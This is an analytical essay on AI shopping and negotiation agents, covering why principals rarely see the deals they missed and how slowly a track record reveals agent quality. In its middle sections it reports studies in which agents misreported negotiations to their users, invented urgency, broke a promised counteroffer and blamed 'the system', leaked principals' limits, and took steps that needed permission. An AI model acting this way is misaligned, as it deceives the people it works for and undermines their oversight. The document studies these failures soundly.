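# Developer reputation as a sign of quality when the results of delegated deals are rarely seen

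## The buyer's problem: choosing an agent whose results cannot be judged

AI shopping agents are programs that take a request in ordinary language, look for sellers, and sometimes bargain and pay on the user's behalf. Until recently, most could only recommend products. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a digital wallet that now lets ChatGPT's agents complete purchases for a limited group of subscribers in the United States. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 percent of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 percent trust it to handle transactions for them. People who delegate a purchase will seldom find out how well the agent did, so they have to choose an agent largely by its developer's reputation. Economists have long studied how much reputation reveals about quality in trades where customers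 cannot judge the work, such as medicine and car repair.

A buyer asks an agent for wireless headphones under $150, the example request in The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, and the agent proposes a pair at $139. The buyer then reviews the item and the total, picks a card and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan, as *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes. The headphones arrive and work, but the buyer does not know whether another shop had the same pair for $119, whether the agent looked there, or whether the seller would have taken less if the agent had asked. The approval step lets the buyer catch a wrong item or a total above the limit, but not a price that is under the limit and $20 too high. OpenAI plans to give its agents more control over time, so some purchases may eventually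 not require approval.

### Principals, agents and providers

The buyer is the principal, the person or firm for whom the agent, an AI system, bargains or transacts. Humans who do similar work are called brokers or advisers here. The provider is the company that develops and runs the agent, and whose name the principal knows. Some providers build the underlying AI model and others adapt another company's model, as Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?*, their survey of what AI agents may do to markets. When the provider has adapted another company's model, the principal may never learn whose model the agent uses.

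Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers to want an AI agent, like a human one, to be capable, to know their preferences and to be faithful to them. The first two qualities make up competence, the agent's ability to get good terms when it tries, which includes working out what the principal needs. The third is loyalty, which means that the agent pursues the principal's interest and not that of the provider, an advertiser or the other side of the deal.

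Competence varies widely between agents. Visa (2026) gave 22 AI models from 12 laboratories 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a TV or a laptop for a customer who had not spelled out all the requirements. To pass, a model had to draw out those requirements in conversation, then choose a suitable product or decline to buy if nothing suited. The best models passed 82.2 percent of attempts and the worst 28.9 percent. The test measures how well a model finds the right product, so a model could do well on it and still be a weak negotiator.

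Loyalty depends more on how the provider makes its money. An earlier OpenAI service, Instant Checkout, charged merchants 4 percent of the value of each transaction, according to Fortune (2026). The provider therefore earned more when the buyer spent more, which conflicts with the interests of a buyer who wants a low price. The fee doesn't show that anyone steered buyers toward more expensive goods or toward merchants who paid. Shahidi and colleagues see a stronger version of the problem in agents that a marketplace runs on its own site, which they call "bowling-shoe" agents, after the shoes that a bowling alley lends its customers. Such an agent is easy to use and well informed about the marketplace, but the marketplace can use it to push its own preferred products or leave out what other sites offer. An agent that the user brings from outside is less exposed to this, though if it is free,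 advertisers may be paying for it.

The last basic term is the comparison deal, the deal that a loyal and competent agent would have reached in the same situation. It may be the same product at a lower price, a different product, or no purchase at all. The principal usually never sees it, because only one agent did the job, and only once. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial market in which AI agents traded the belongings of the company's staff, people with a weaker model got worse deals and did not notice.

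### Hidden quality and hidden conduct

Economists divide the trouble that such ignorance causes into two parts, according to when it arises.

Adverse selection arises when buyers cannot judge quality before they choose. In the textbook case, buyers of used cars cannot tell a sound car from a bad one, so both sell for the same price. Owners of sound cars would be selling at a loss, so they tend to keep them, and most of the cars for sale are then bad. Something similar could happen with agents. Suppose two providers each charge $10 a month, and one spends far more on computing so that its agent can contact more sellers and bargain for longer. If customers can't see the difference in results, that provider cannot charge more for it and will be under pressure to cut back to its rival's standard or leave the business.

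Moral hazard arises when a buyer cannot see how a provider behaves after being chosen. A taxi driver who can take the shortest route, and may have taken it yesterday, can still go the long way round with a passenger who doesn't know the city. Similarly, an agent's provider can sign up customers with a good service and later reduce the computing it spends on each task, or begin to favour sellers who pay a commission. Shading means giving the principal a slightly worse deal than was available, to the gain of the provider or a third party. It can happen without a false statement or a missing parcel, through a price somewhat higher than necessary.

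A customer facing adverse selection needs to find out which provider is good. That is not enough under moral hazard, because a capable provider may have stopped trying. A loyalty problem can take either form, since some agents may favour the provider's partners from release, while others may start only after they have won many users.

### Search, experience and credence goods

How bad these problems get depends on what the buyer can learn and when. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality buyers can inspect before they pay, from experience goods, whose quality they discover by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the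 buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. Repairs are the standard example, because a car's owner can tell that it runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

The taxi ride is the stock example closest to a delegated purchase. A passenger new to the city knows the fare and that the ride ended at the right address, but not what the shortest route would have cost.

A purchase through an agent has qualities of each kind. The principal can inspect the subscription fee and the list of features in advance. After a few purchases, the principal knows from experience whether the agent buys the right things, keeps to the budget and avoids shops that never deliver. But whether the terms were as good as they could have been remains a matter of credence, even after twenty purchases. A principal can therefore have good reasons to be satisfied, but those reasons all come from the parts of the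 service that the principal can observe.

The quality of a deal is the difference between the price the principal paid and the price in the comparison deal, and the receipt shows only the first. A deal can therefore be a credence good even though its price is known. For a boxed product with a public list price, the comparison is easy to find, and the buyer of the headphones could do it with a ten-minute search. For a used car, a contractor's quote or a flat to rent, there is often nothing to look up. The seller's lowest price was never public, and it may have depended on what the agent said and how long it held out. Even where a search would work, it takes time that the principal hoped to save by delegating, and an hour is a lot to spend on learning whether an agent lost you $25. Whether a deal is a credence good thus depends partly on how much effort it takes to check. The same agent may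 provide something near an experience good when it reorders paper towels and a nearly pure credence good when it negotiates a lease.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways an expert can exploit a customer's ignorance, and these apply fairly well to agents. Undertreatment is providing a cheap service when the customer needed a thorough one, such as checking three sellers when a wider search would have been worth its cost. Overtreatment is providing an expensive service that adds nothing of value, such as buying the professional model for someone who will use it twice a year. Overcharging is billing for work that nobody did, as when an agent that charges per seller contacted reports forty but contacted only five. In car repair, a customer at least notices undertreatment when the car still won't start. A customer whose agent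 searched too little gets a working product at a plausible price, so undertreatment is hidden as well.

Some evidence suggests that experts do take advantage of knowing more than their customers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was about a third more likely than physicians and their families to undergo one of seven major operations, and a US Department of Transportation survey that classed more than half of auto repairs as unnecessary. The Swiss figure is more relevant here because physicians have the knowledge that ordinary patients lack. It isn't conclusive, since physicians may also be healthier or more wary of surgery.

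Markets can keep experts honest without reputation. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts choose to post prices that leave them no reason to cheat if three conditions hold. Customers must be alike. Diagnosis and treatment must be so closely linked that the same expert does both. And either the customer can verify which treatment the expert carried out, or a liability rule protects the customer from a cheap treatment that doesn't solve the problem.

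Delegated deals mostly fail to meet that last condition. The "treatment" here is the searching and bargaining, which the principal doesn't see, and a log of it would mean little to someone who doesn't know what a good negotiation looks like. Liability works for headphones that arrive broken. It could extend to a best-price guarantee on goods with public prices, because both sides can look those up. But when the price comes out of a private negotiation, it is hard to see what a guarantee would refer to. The model also leaves out differences in experts' ability and effort because they are less specific to credence goods. Both have to be considered for AI agents, as the spread in Visa's results shows for ability.

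Paying by results is another remedy, but it also requires the principal to judge the results. In *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, Bester and Dahm study an expert whose diagnostic effort nobody else can observe, so payment can depend only on the customer's own report of whether the cheap treatment worked. A principal who has never seen the comparison deal cannot make even that kind of report.

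### The two jobs of a good name

Without verification, liability or payment by results, a buyer falls back on reputation, which is what buyers believe about a provider based on the record under its name. Reputation can help buyers tell good providers from bad ones (screening), which addresses adverse selection. It can also make providers behave well for fear of losing business (discipline), which addresses moral hazard.

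Reputation can screen providers without disciplining them, or discipline them without screening, though people tend to treat the two as one ("they wouldn't risk their name"). Imagine a provider that has run a skilful and honest agent for five years, so that customers have correctly learned to trust it. The provider then starts to shade its deals, making them 3 percent worse for customers. They rarely see a comparison deal, and after five good years they explain away the odd bad price and stay. If the provider foresees this, its reputation gives it no strong reason to hold back. The customers' belief was accurate when they formed it, but it fails to discipline the provider partly because they hold it so firmly.

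Fear of a newspaper story could keep every provider in a market from taking secret commissions. Customers could then trust every provider's motives, but the agents might still differ widely in how well they bargain. If customers cannot see those differences, the providers' reputations would not help them choose the best bargainer.

Screening and discipline also depend on different facts. Screening requires lasting differences between providers and enough observations to reveal them. For discipline to work, customers must notice when deals get worse and leave because of it, and the business they take with them must be worth more to the provider than what it gained by shading. Evidence that well-regarded providers have given better deals in the past is relevant to screening, but it gives little indication of how they will act once shading becomes profitable.

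### A household and its twenty purchases

Suppose a household delegates 20 purchases a year to an agent, including appliances, flights, furniture and a few repairs, at about $500 each, or $10,000 in all. Suppose also that a good agent pays $25 less per purchase, on average, than a poor one. The good agent then saves the household 5 percent, or $500 a year. If the household knew for certain which agent was which, it should be willing to pay up to about $40 a month more for the good one.

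Prices also vary for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a shop clearing its stock or the household needing a flight in a holiday week. This variation has a standard deviation of $75, three times the gap between the agents. If a good and a poor agent each bought the same item on separate occasions, and the variation followed a bell curve, the poor agent would get the lower price about 41 percent of the time.

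The household sees what it paid in all 20 purchases, but it learns about the comparison deal in only one out of ten, perhaps because a neighbour bought the same dishwasher or a relative in the trade remarks on the price. This fraction is the observation share, q, so here q = 0.1. The household therefore gets about two useful observations a year, and the $75 of ordinary variation makes each one less precise, since the neighbour bought from another shop in another month. With so little information, the household is slow to learn which sort of agent it has.

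All five figures (the number of purchases, their price, the gap between the agents, the standard deviation and q) are invented, though none is extreme. The observation share, q, is the most likely to differ from case to case. It would be much higher for someone who buys only goods with public prices, and close to zero for a firm that negotiates one-off contracts.

The poor agent in the example may lack competence, in which case only the sellers gain the $25 on each purchase. Or its provider may be shading, and if the provider received the whole difference as commission, it would collect $500 a year from this one household. The provider has to weigh that gain against the risk that customers notice and leave, and whether the risk is large enough to keep it honest depends heavily on q. The household can't tell the two cases apart, because in both it sees 20 receipts for about $500 each.

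## What principals notice about the deals made for them

The household in the example learns little because it sees only one price for each purchase. In its trial market, Project Deal, Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and goods, varied the model behind some of the agents, and then showed each person all four results. The participants still gave little sign that they could tell the stronger agents from the weaker ones.

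### An office market run four times

The company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a $100 budget. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became the agents' instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without asking their principals for advice or approval.

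In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants did not know how the runs differed or in which one they would actually hand over the goods. That was one of the all-Opus runs, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

The stronger model got better terms as both seller and buyer. Anthropic compared prices for the same item across runs and estimated that an Opus agent sold it for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and bought it for $2.45 less. In a more direct comparison of the 44 items that an Opus agent sold in one mixed run and a Haiku agent sold in the other, the gap was $3.64. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did. The mean price in the market was about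 $20, so a buyer with the weaker agent overpaid by roughly 12 percent, compared with 5 percent in the household example. Some of the gap may reflect which deals the agents pursued rather than how well they bargained, because nobody assigned the trades at random.

Participants' opinions of Opus and Haiku deals differed much less than the prices did. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also ranked their results from the four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 ranked the Haiku run higher.

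### How much 17 against 11 can show

The data support the claim that people with the weaker model did not reliably notice their disadvantage. Anthropic's conclusion, that they did not seem to notice it, is stronger. The 28 people split 17 to 11 when they ranked the two runs. If they had all ranked by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would occur about 35% of the time, so the result is compatible with no perceived difference.

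But the result is just as compatible with a weak ability to see the difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of people who prefer their Opus run is about 42 to 76 percent. If the true share were 70 percent, a sample of 28 would produce a statistically significant result only about half the time. So the experiment makes it unlikely that nearly everyone can see the difference, but it doesn't rule out that a modest majority can.

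The fairness ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem. A Haiku agent that sells too cheaply is unfair to the seller, and one that pays too much is unfair to the buyer. If the two ends of the scale stand for buyer and seller, these errors would shift the ratings in opposite directions, and the average could stay near 4 even if people noticed both. The rankings have a different problem because people ranked whole bundles of purchases and sales. Someone who badly wanted a bike would probably prefer a run in which they got one to a run with slightly better prices for everything else.

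The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents. They were spending money it had given them and trading with colleagues, and one asked to be thought of as "nice and not a haggler." They may have cared less about $2.45 than a household cares about the price of its fridge, and so looked less closely. But they probably know AI models better than most customers do, and they saw four outcomes where a customer sees one. Ordinary customers would probably do no better, but this sample cannot establish that. The evidence for the price gap within this group is stronger because Anthropic assigned the models at random.

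People with Haiku closed about two fewer deals each. This part of their disadvantage left them nothing to notice, because there is no record of a sale that never happens.

Customers can judge other parts of an agent's work quite well. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like. Participants also ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their principals, which a reader can discover by opening the book. The model behind the agent also affected the bargaining results more than the instructions did, but the researchers learned this by rerunning every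 trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, which an auditor could do but a customer could not.

### Closed deals that breach a duty

When a principal has no other deal to compare against, the most obvious sign of success is that the agent reached an agreement. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested how reliable that sign is using SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a benchmark that places an agent between a simulated principal and a scripted opponent in 252 situations, such as disputing a medical bill, asking for a refund or selling a bicycle. The agent faces each situation under seven different tactics, for a total of 1,764 scenarios.

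The principal sets a limit that the agent must never go beyond and a range of offers that the agent may accept only after asking. The agent may also need permission to share some documents. In 30 percent of the situations, the principal tightens the limit partway through. The opponent follows fixed rules. It starts with an extreme offer and concedes a set fraction each round. It concedes more if the agent produces relevant evidence or escalates the complaint. If the agent reveals the principal's limit, the opponent offers exactly that amount and concedes nothing more.

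Liu borrowed five duties from agency law, which governs people who act for others. The duties are loyalty, obedience, confidentiality, candor and diligence, and the main results are counts of breaches of the first three. An agent breaches loyalty if it accepts terms worse than the principal's limit, obedience if it takes a step that needed permission, and confidentiality if it reveals private facts or the limit itself. This sense of loyalty is much narrower than pursuing the principal's interest, because an agent can stay within the limit while leaving most of the available gain to the other side.

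Seventeen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reached 13,755 agreements in the test. The agent breached at least one of the three duties in 48 percent of them. The share ranged from 18 to 96 percent depending on the model.

A principal could catch some of these breaches. The final terms show when an agent has settled for less than the limit, which happened in 1 to 26 percent of negotiations, depending on the model. They don't show when an agent has told the opponent the limit, which 16 of the 17 models did more often than they settled below it, at rates of up to 80 percent. In one negotiation over an internet bill, the opponent offered a credit of $140. The agent asked for $165 but revealed in the same message that its client would settle for $145, and the deal closed at $145. The client would see a settlement within her limit and slightly above the first offer, so she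 would have little reason to complain.

Liu also measured how much such a slip reduces the gain from a deal. A simple rule-following agent, which never disclosed anything, captured on average 70 percent of the gain a faithful agent could have reached. When Liu added a single sentence stating the limit and left the strategy unchanged, the agent captured none of the gain.

Models that reached more agreements also tended to be more faithful (rank correlation 0.90), so a record of many closed deals could help someone compare agents, though they could learn little from it about any single deal.

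The 48 percent figure also doesn't estimate the rate for services that people pay for. Liu tested models of up to 120 billion parameters and none of the strongest commercial ones. The principals were simulated, and the opponent exploited a disclosed limit more aggressively than today's AI negotiators usually do. The opponent's behavior affects how much a disclosure hurts the principal more than how often disclosures occur.

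### Negotiations with the principal present

A cautious principal might take part in the first few negotiations and judge the agent by those. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this approach. Its test framework, PRESENT, compares the same negotiation with and without a user taking part. The tests cover eight models and seven bargaining games, including the sale of a used car and the division of camping supplies, for 11,200 runs in all.

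In half of the runs, each agent worked only from a written description of what its user wanted. In the other half, another AI model played the user on one side, briefing the agent, answering its questions and having to approve the final deal. Like most principals, this user could read the agent's messages to them but not its exchange with the other side.

Agents with a user present obtained payouts 13.7 percent higher on average than agents without one. The gain ranged from about 36 percent in a simple sale of one item to about 1 percent in the used-car sale, and was undetectable in two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods. It disappeared when the user was passive and sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you," and was 7 percent when the user gave guidance at the start and was passive afterwards. The improvement therefore came from what the user contributed,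 not from the agent being watched. A principal who coaches an agent through five purchases and then leaves it alone may have judged it on better results than it will later achieve.

Agents also misled some of the users who took part. In 14.3 percent of the games with a user, the agent misreported the negotiation to that user, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or invented a reason to hurry. The researchers used another AI model to find these cases in the transcripts. One agent pushed its user to accept by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, which the seller had never said. Another promised the passive user a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and blamed "the system." The rate ranged from 1.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. It had practically no correlation with the payout, so a principal cannot take a good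 price as a sign that the agent described the negotiation honestly.

An agent cannot mislead a user who isn't there, so the 14.3 percent does not mean that agents treat absent users more honestly. The researchers could compare only conduct toward the other side, where 2.6 percent of agents misbehaved without a user present and 5.5 percent did with one. Negotiations that a principal joins can therefore differ in both price and conduct from those the agent handles alone.

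The users in the previous study were simulated by a capable AI model, and real people may give worse guidance. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three with different kinds of AI help. In one game the AI recommended moves, in another it commented on the player's own proposals, and in a third it could play the turn itself. The recommendations were the favourite of 44 percent of participants, and only 19 percent preferred to let the AI play. Yet the groups' total gains rose significantly only when people could hand over their turns. The AI's proposals created more joint gain than the players' own in every version, but players who had the final say often changed or ignored the AI's proposals.

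Pan and colleagues measured one side's payout, while Zhu and colleagues measured the gains of the whole group. The two studies do not settle whether a human principal should step in, but the chip game shows that people do not always prefer the kind of help that works best.

### Why people are satisfied with a deal

*Disconnecting Negotiated Outcomes and Evaluations* (Galinsky, Medvec and Mussweiler, 2002) studied people who negotiated for themselves. Some focused on their target, the price they hoped for, and others on their lower bound, the worst terms they would accept. Those who focused on their target got better deals but were less satisfied with them, probably because each group judged its result against the number it had in mind, and a good price can fall short of an ambitious target.

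Their final experiment tested this by reminding negotiators of their lower bound after the bargaining was over, then asking how satisfied they were. Those who had focused on their targets became more satisfied, although their deals had not changed. Once both groups were comparing their deals with the same number, better deals also brought more satisfaction.

In a delegated purchase, much of that reference point may come from the agent. Suppose one agent tells the household to expect to pay about $560 for a washing machine, then buys it for $520. Another agent estimates $480 and buys the same machine for $500. The household may well be happier with the first agent, even though the machine cost $20 more. An agent could produce this effect without lying, just by giving a cautious estimate.

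Other people's results provide a second point of reference. According to *What makes negotiators happy* (Novemsky and Schweitzer, 2004), a buyer might compare their share of the gain from the deal with the seller's, or compare the price they paid with what other people in a similar situation paid. Both comparisons affected satisfaction, but the one with outsiders mattered more, according to *Compare and contrast*, a summary from the Program on Negotiation, a research centre at Harvard. This is fairly encouraging for reputation, since it means that people respond to evidence about the comparison deal when they have some, though principals don't often get it.

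How a negotiation goes also affects satisfaction. The Program on Negotiation's *The Value of Satisfaction* describes how Jared Curhan, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Heng Xu surveyed everyday negotiators about what they valued and had professionals sort the answers. The resulting questionnaire, the Subjective Value Inventory, has four parts, which cover feelings about the outcome, oneself, the process and the relationship with the other side. Even the part on the outcome measures how the result felt, so someone can score high on all four after a poor deal.

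The speed of a deal can mislead people too. In *The Dissatisfaction of Having Your First Offer Accepted*, Galinsky, Seiden and colleagues (2002) found that negotiators whose first offer is accepted at once are more likely to think about how they could have done better. A buyer whose agent reports six rounds of haggling may feel better served than one whose agent got the same price in a single message. The principal was not there, so most of what they know about the process comes from the agent's own report. A star rating given just after the purchase would mostly reflect these impressions.

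### When a comparison comes to light

Principals most often compare their deals with posted prices. For example, a buyer may see the same headphones in a shop window or an advertisement a week after the agent bought them. The comparison works only for standard goods, and it works best soon after the purchase, while the posted price is still a fair guide to what the agent could have found.

Friends, neighbours and colleagues are another source. People care most about how they stand relative to those around them, according to the Program on Negotiation's *Social Comparisons in Negotiation*, so they are likely to be interested in what a neighbour paid. This source works best for things that many people in one place buy at about the same time, such as broadband contracts, school trips or flats in the same building. It can reveal some negotiated prices that no website lists, such as the rent next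 door. But people also prefer to compare themselves with those who have done worse, which would tend to make their own agent look better than it is. Jobs also differ, so a neighbour's higher quote for a kitchen may only mean that the kitchen is bigger.

Sometimes a later offer reveals that a better deal was possible. An insurer's rival quotes a lower premium at renewal time, or a supplier that lost a contract returns a year later with a better price. Such offers are most likely when a deal comes up for renewal, while a house sale or a legal settlement happens once and seldom gets a second bid. The delay also makes a later offer harder to interpret, since a lower quote may mean that last year's deal was bad or that prices have fallen since.

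None of these sources helps much when an agent misses a deal it should have made. A principal who hears that no suitable flat was available will usually not think about the flats the agent missed, unless a friend happens to rent one.

The household's evidence about its agent can be uneven. Suppose its 20 purchases a year are eight appliances, six flights, four pieces of furniture and two repairs, and that a comparison turns up for 15 percent of the appliances, 10 percent of the flights, 5 percent of the furniture and none of the repairs. That makes 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2 comparisons a year, which matches the observation share of 0.1 assumed earlier. Nine-tenths of them concern appliances and flights, where prices are public and there is usually little to negotiate. The household could come to trust its agent on that evidence even if the agent overpaid for every repair.

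## How slowly a track record separates good agents from poor ones

Suppose the household records every comparison it sees and uses the list to judge its agent. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, a survey of economic research, call the simplest version of this task "pure learning." In this model, sellers differ in ability, which they cannot change, and buyers gradually learn it from results. A seller's reputation is the probability buyers assign to its being good.

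Bar-Isaac and Tadelis count the speed of learning from a track record among the main factors that decide how well reputation works. Judging an agent is harder for a household than it would be if the agent's quality were fixed, because providers keep changing the models behind their agents.

### What one comparison can show

Suppose agents are either good or poor, and the household initially thinks the two are equally likely. Whenever it can check a purchase, it compares the price with a benchmark, the average price a good agent pays for that item. As before, prices have a standard deviation of $75, and a poor agent pays $25 more on average than a good one.

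Call a comparison favourable if the household paid no more than the benchmark. A good agent produces a favourable comparison 50 percent of the time and a poor one 37 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the agent is good:

P(good | favourable) = (0.5 × 0.50) / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.37) = 0.575

P(good | unfavourable) = (0.5 × 0.50) / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.63) = 0.44

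One comparison moves the household's estimate of the probability that the agent is good from 50 percent to either 57.5 or 44 percent. The size of the overpayment adds a little information. If the household paid $100 above the benchmark, the probability falls to about 40 percent, because a poor agent is only about one and a half times as likely as a good one to produce that result.

An ordinary online purchase is more informative about quality than the household's comparison. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, asked 1,000 American online shoppers about sellers on eBay. On average, respondents put the chance of a good experience at 88 percent with a high-quality seller and 49 percent with a lesser one, and they thought 69 percent of new sellers were high-quality. On those figures, one good experience raises the probability that a seller is high-quality from 69 to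 80 percent, and one bad experience lowers it to 34 percent. Starting from 69 percent, the household's comparison would raise the probability only to 75 percent or lower it only to 64 percent.

### How many comparisons it takes

Averaging several comparisons reduces the effect of luck. If one comparison has a standard deviation of sd, the average of n comparisons has a standard deviation of sd/√n, so averaging 25 comparisons reduces it from $75 to $15.

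The household also needs a cut-off, an average overpayment above which it will conclude that the agent is poor. Any cut-off risks condemning a good agent or missing a poor one. Suppose the household accepts a 5 percent chance of the first mistake and a 20 percent chance of the second, as researchers often do. On a bell curve, 5 percent of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and 20 percent lie more than 0.842 below it. Calling these numbers z1 and z2, the cut-off has to satisfy two conditions:

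cut-off = z1 × sd/√n (a good agent exceeds it 5 percent of the time)

cut-off = gap − z2 × sd/√n (a poor agent stays under it 20 percent of the time)

Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n = ((z1 + z2) × sd / gap)²

In the example, this is (2.487 × 75 / 25)², or about 56 comparisons, with a cut-off of about $16.50. The household makes 20 purchases a year, so it would need nearly three years if it could check every purchase, and about 28 years at an observation share of 0.1.

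Because the formula squares the ratio of noise to gap, halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons:

| Gap between good and poor agent, per $500 purchase | Comparisons needed | Years if the household checks every purchase | Years at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 223 | 11 | 111 |
| $25 | 56 | 2.8 | 28 |
| $50 | 14 | 0.7 | 7 |
| $100 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 |

A household can therefore use a track record to identify a really bad agent within a few years, but not one that is 5 percent worse than it should be. These figures assume that the household knows the benchmark exactly. If it only has a neighbour's price for the same dishwasher, which varies as much as its own, the number of comparisons it needs doubles to 112, which takes 56 years instead of 28. The figures also leave out rare large losses, which take even longer to show up in a record.

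A household may not need a scientific standard of proof to change a subscription. If two agents cost the same, it can choose whichever one its evidence favours, even slightly. Starting from even odds, that choice would be right 59 percent of the time after one year, but it would take ten years to reach 77 percent.

Hui and colleagues estimate from sales data and simulations that eBay buyers could classify 95 percent of sellers correctly after 25 transactions, about 17 of them rated. With the same initial belief, the household could classify 82 percent of agents correctly after 25 comparisons and would need a little over 90 to reach 95 percent. Collecting 25 comparisons also takes more than twelve years, whereas an eBay seller can complete 25 sales in weeks.

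Car insurance is a closer human parallel, because customers learn how good an insurer is mainly when they make a claim. *Services as Experience Goods* (Israel, 2005) followed 18,595 customers of one firm. They tended to join with too high an opinion of it, and experience generally disappointed them. But claims were infrequent, and customers became locked in over time, so what they learned had less effect on whether they stayed.

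People may also learn less from their evidence than Bayes' rule allows. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 people 30 decisions each, such as judging whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent, and participants found out at once whether each answer was correct. Yet those who had no other information about the systems hardly improved their estimates of how many were bad. They guessed too high when three in ten were bad and too low when six or nine were. The researchers replaced the ten systems after every decision, so participants could learn about the market but could not find one reliable system and keep using it. Still, their task was far easier than the household's, because the gap in quality was huge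 and they got feedback every time.

### Disloyalty or incompetence

Suppose the household collects its 56 comparisons and finds that it overpaid by $25 on average. It still does not know whether the agent negotiates poorly or the provider is shading the deals, because it can see only the sum of the two losses from prices.

The household's next step depends on the cause. A weak negotiator may still be worth keeping for routine purchases, or may do better with clearer instructions. If the provider is shading, its past record is a poor guide to its future conduct. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis advise researchers to be clear about what a reputation is a reputation for.

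The pattern of overpayment could sometimes distinguish the two. Suppose half of the household's purchases come from sellers who pay the provider a commission, and the household overpays by $50 on each of those purchases and on no others. The same 56 comparisons, 28 from each group of sellers, would be enough to detect the difference with the same error rates as before. But the household would have to know which sellers paid commissions, and an agent that is worse at bargaining with certain sellers could produce the same pattern.

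### The comparisons that happen to turn up

The calculations so far treat the comparisons as a random sample of the household's purchases, but most comparisons concern appliances and flights, where an agent has little room to do badly. Suppose the poor agent matches the good one on those and loses its whole $500 a year on furniture and repairs, which make up six of the 20 purchases. The gap on those six is then about $83 each, but they supply only one comparison in ten. A household that averaged all its comparisons would need about 500 of them, which would take 250 years to collect. If it knew to look only at furniture, it would need about five, which would take 25 years at one every five years.

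Selection can also bias the average. If neighbours mention a price only when it was lower than usual, the prices the household hears will average about $60 below the norm, given the same $75 of variation. Judged against those prices, a good agent would look worse than a poor one really is. More comparisons would make this error more convincing, because a larger sample reduces the effect of luck but not bias.

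Selected evidence is still useful to someone who knows how it was selected. Buyers on eBay are less likely to leave a rating after a bad experience. Hui and colleagues find that learning is fast anyway, but the buyers in their simulations know about this habit and allow for it, whereas the household does not know which experiences its neighbours tend to leave unreported.

### Records that end early

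The household collects evidence about its agent only while using it. Suppose it drops the agent if the two comparisons in the first year show an average overpayment of more than $25. It would then drop a poor agent half the time, and bad luck would lead it to drop a good one 32 percent of the time. A household that wrongly keeps a poor agent continues to gather evidence and may eventually correct the mistake, but one that wrongly drops a good agent gathers no more and will probably go on believing that the agent was poor.

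Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. They argued that this kind of learning can produce behaviour that looks like a dislike of risk or change. Denrell's later *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who use the disappointing option less often without giving it up. This could easily happen with agents. After one bad experience, a household might keep the agent for paper towels but take back the big purchases. The record would then grow most slowly where the agent's skill matters most.

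The effect also shapes what other people hear about an agent. Former users usually left when their opinion of it was low, and that opinion stays fixed. The users who remain are disproportionately those whose first results were lucky.

### What the provider can measure

A provider with a million such households handles 20 million purchases a year, or about 55,000 a day. It can test whether one version of its agent gets better prices than another by randomly assigning purchases to the two versions. With the same $25 gap, variation and error rates as before, it would need 112 purchases for each version, which would take less than six minutes to collect. In a full day, it could detect a gap of about $1.60 per purchase, which would take a single household nearly 7,000 years.

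This calculation is simplified. A real provider would first have to work out the normal price of thousands of different items, and one morning's purchases might not be typical. A random test also compares the two versions only with each other, and both could fall short of the comparison deal. But the provider has the records, knows which sellers pay it, and can rerun a negotiation as often as it likes, so it can investigate most of what the household can only guess at.

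Project Deal shows the same imbalance on a small scale. Using data from 782 deals, Anthropic could measure a price gap between its two models, but the participants' rankings did not reliably reveal it.

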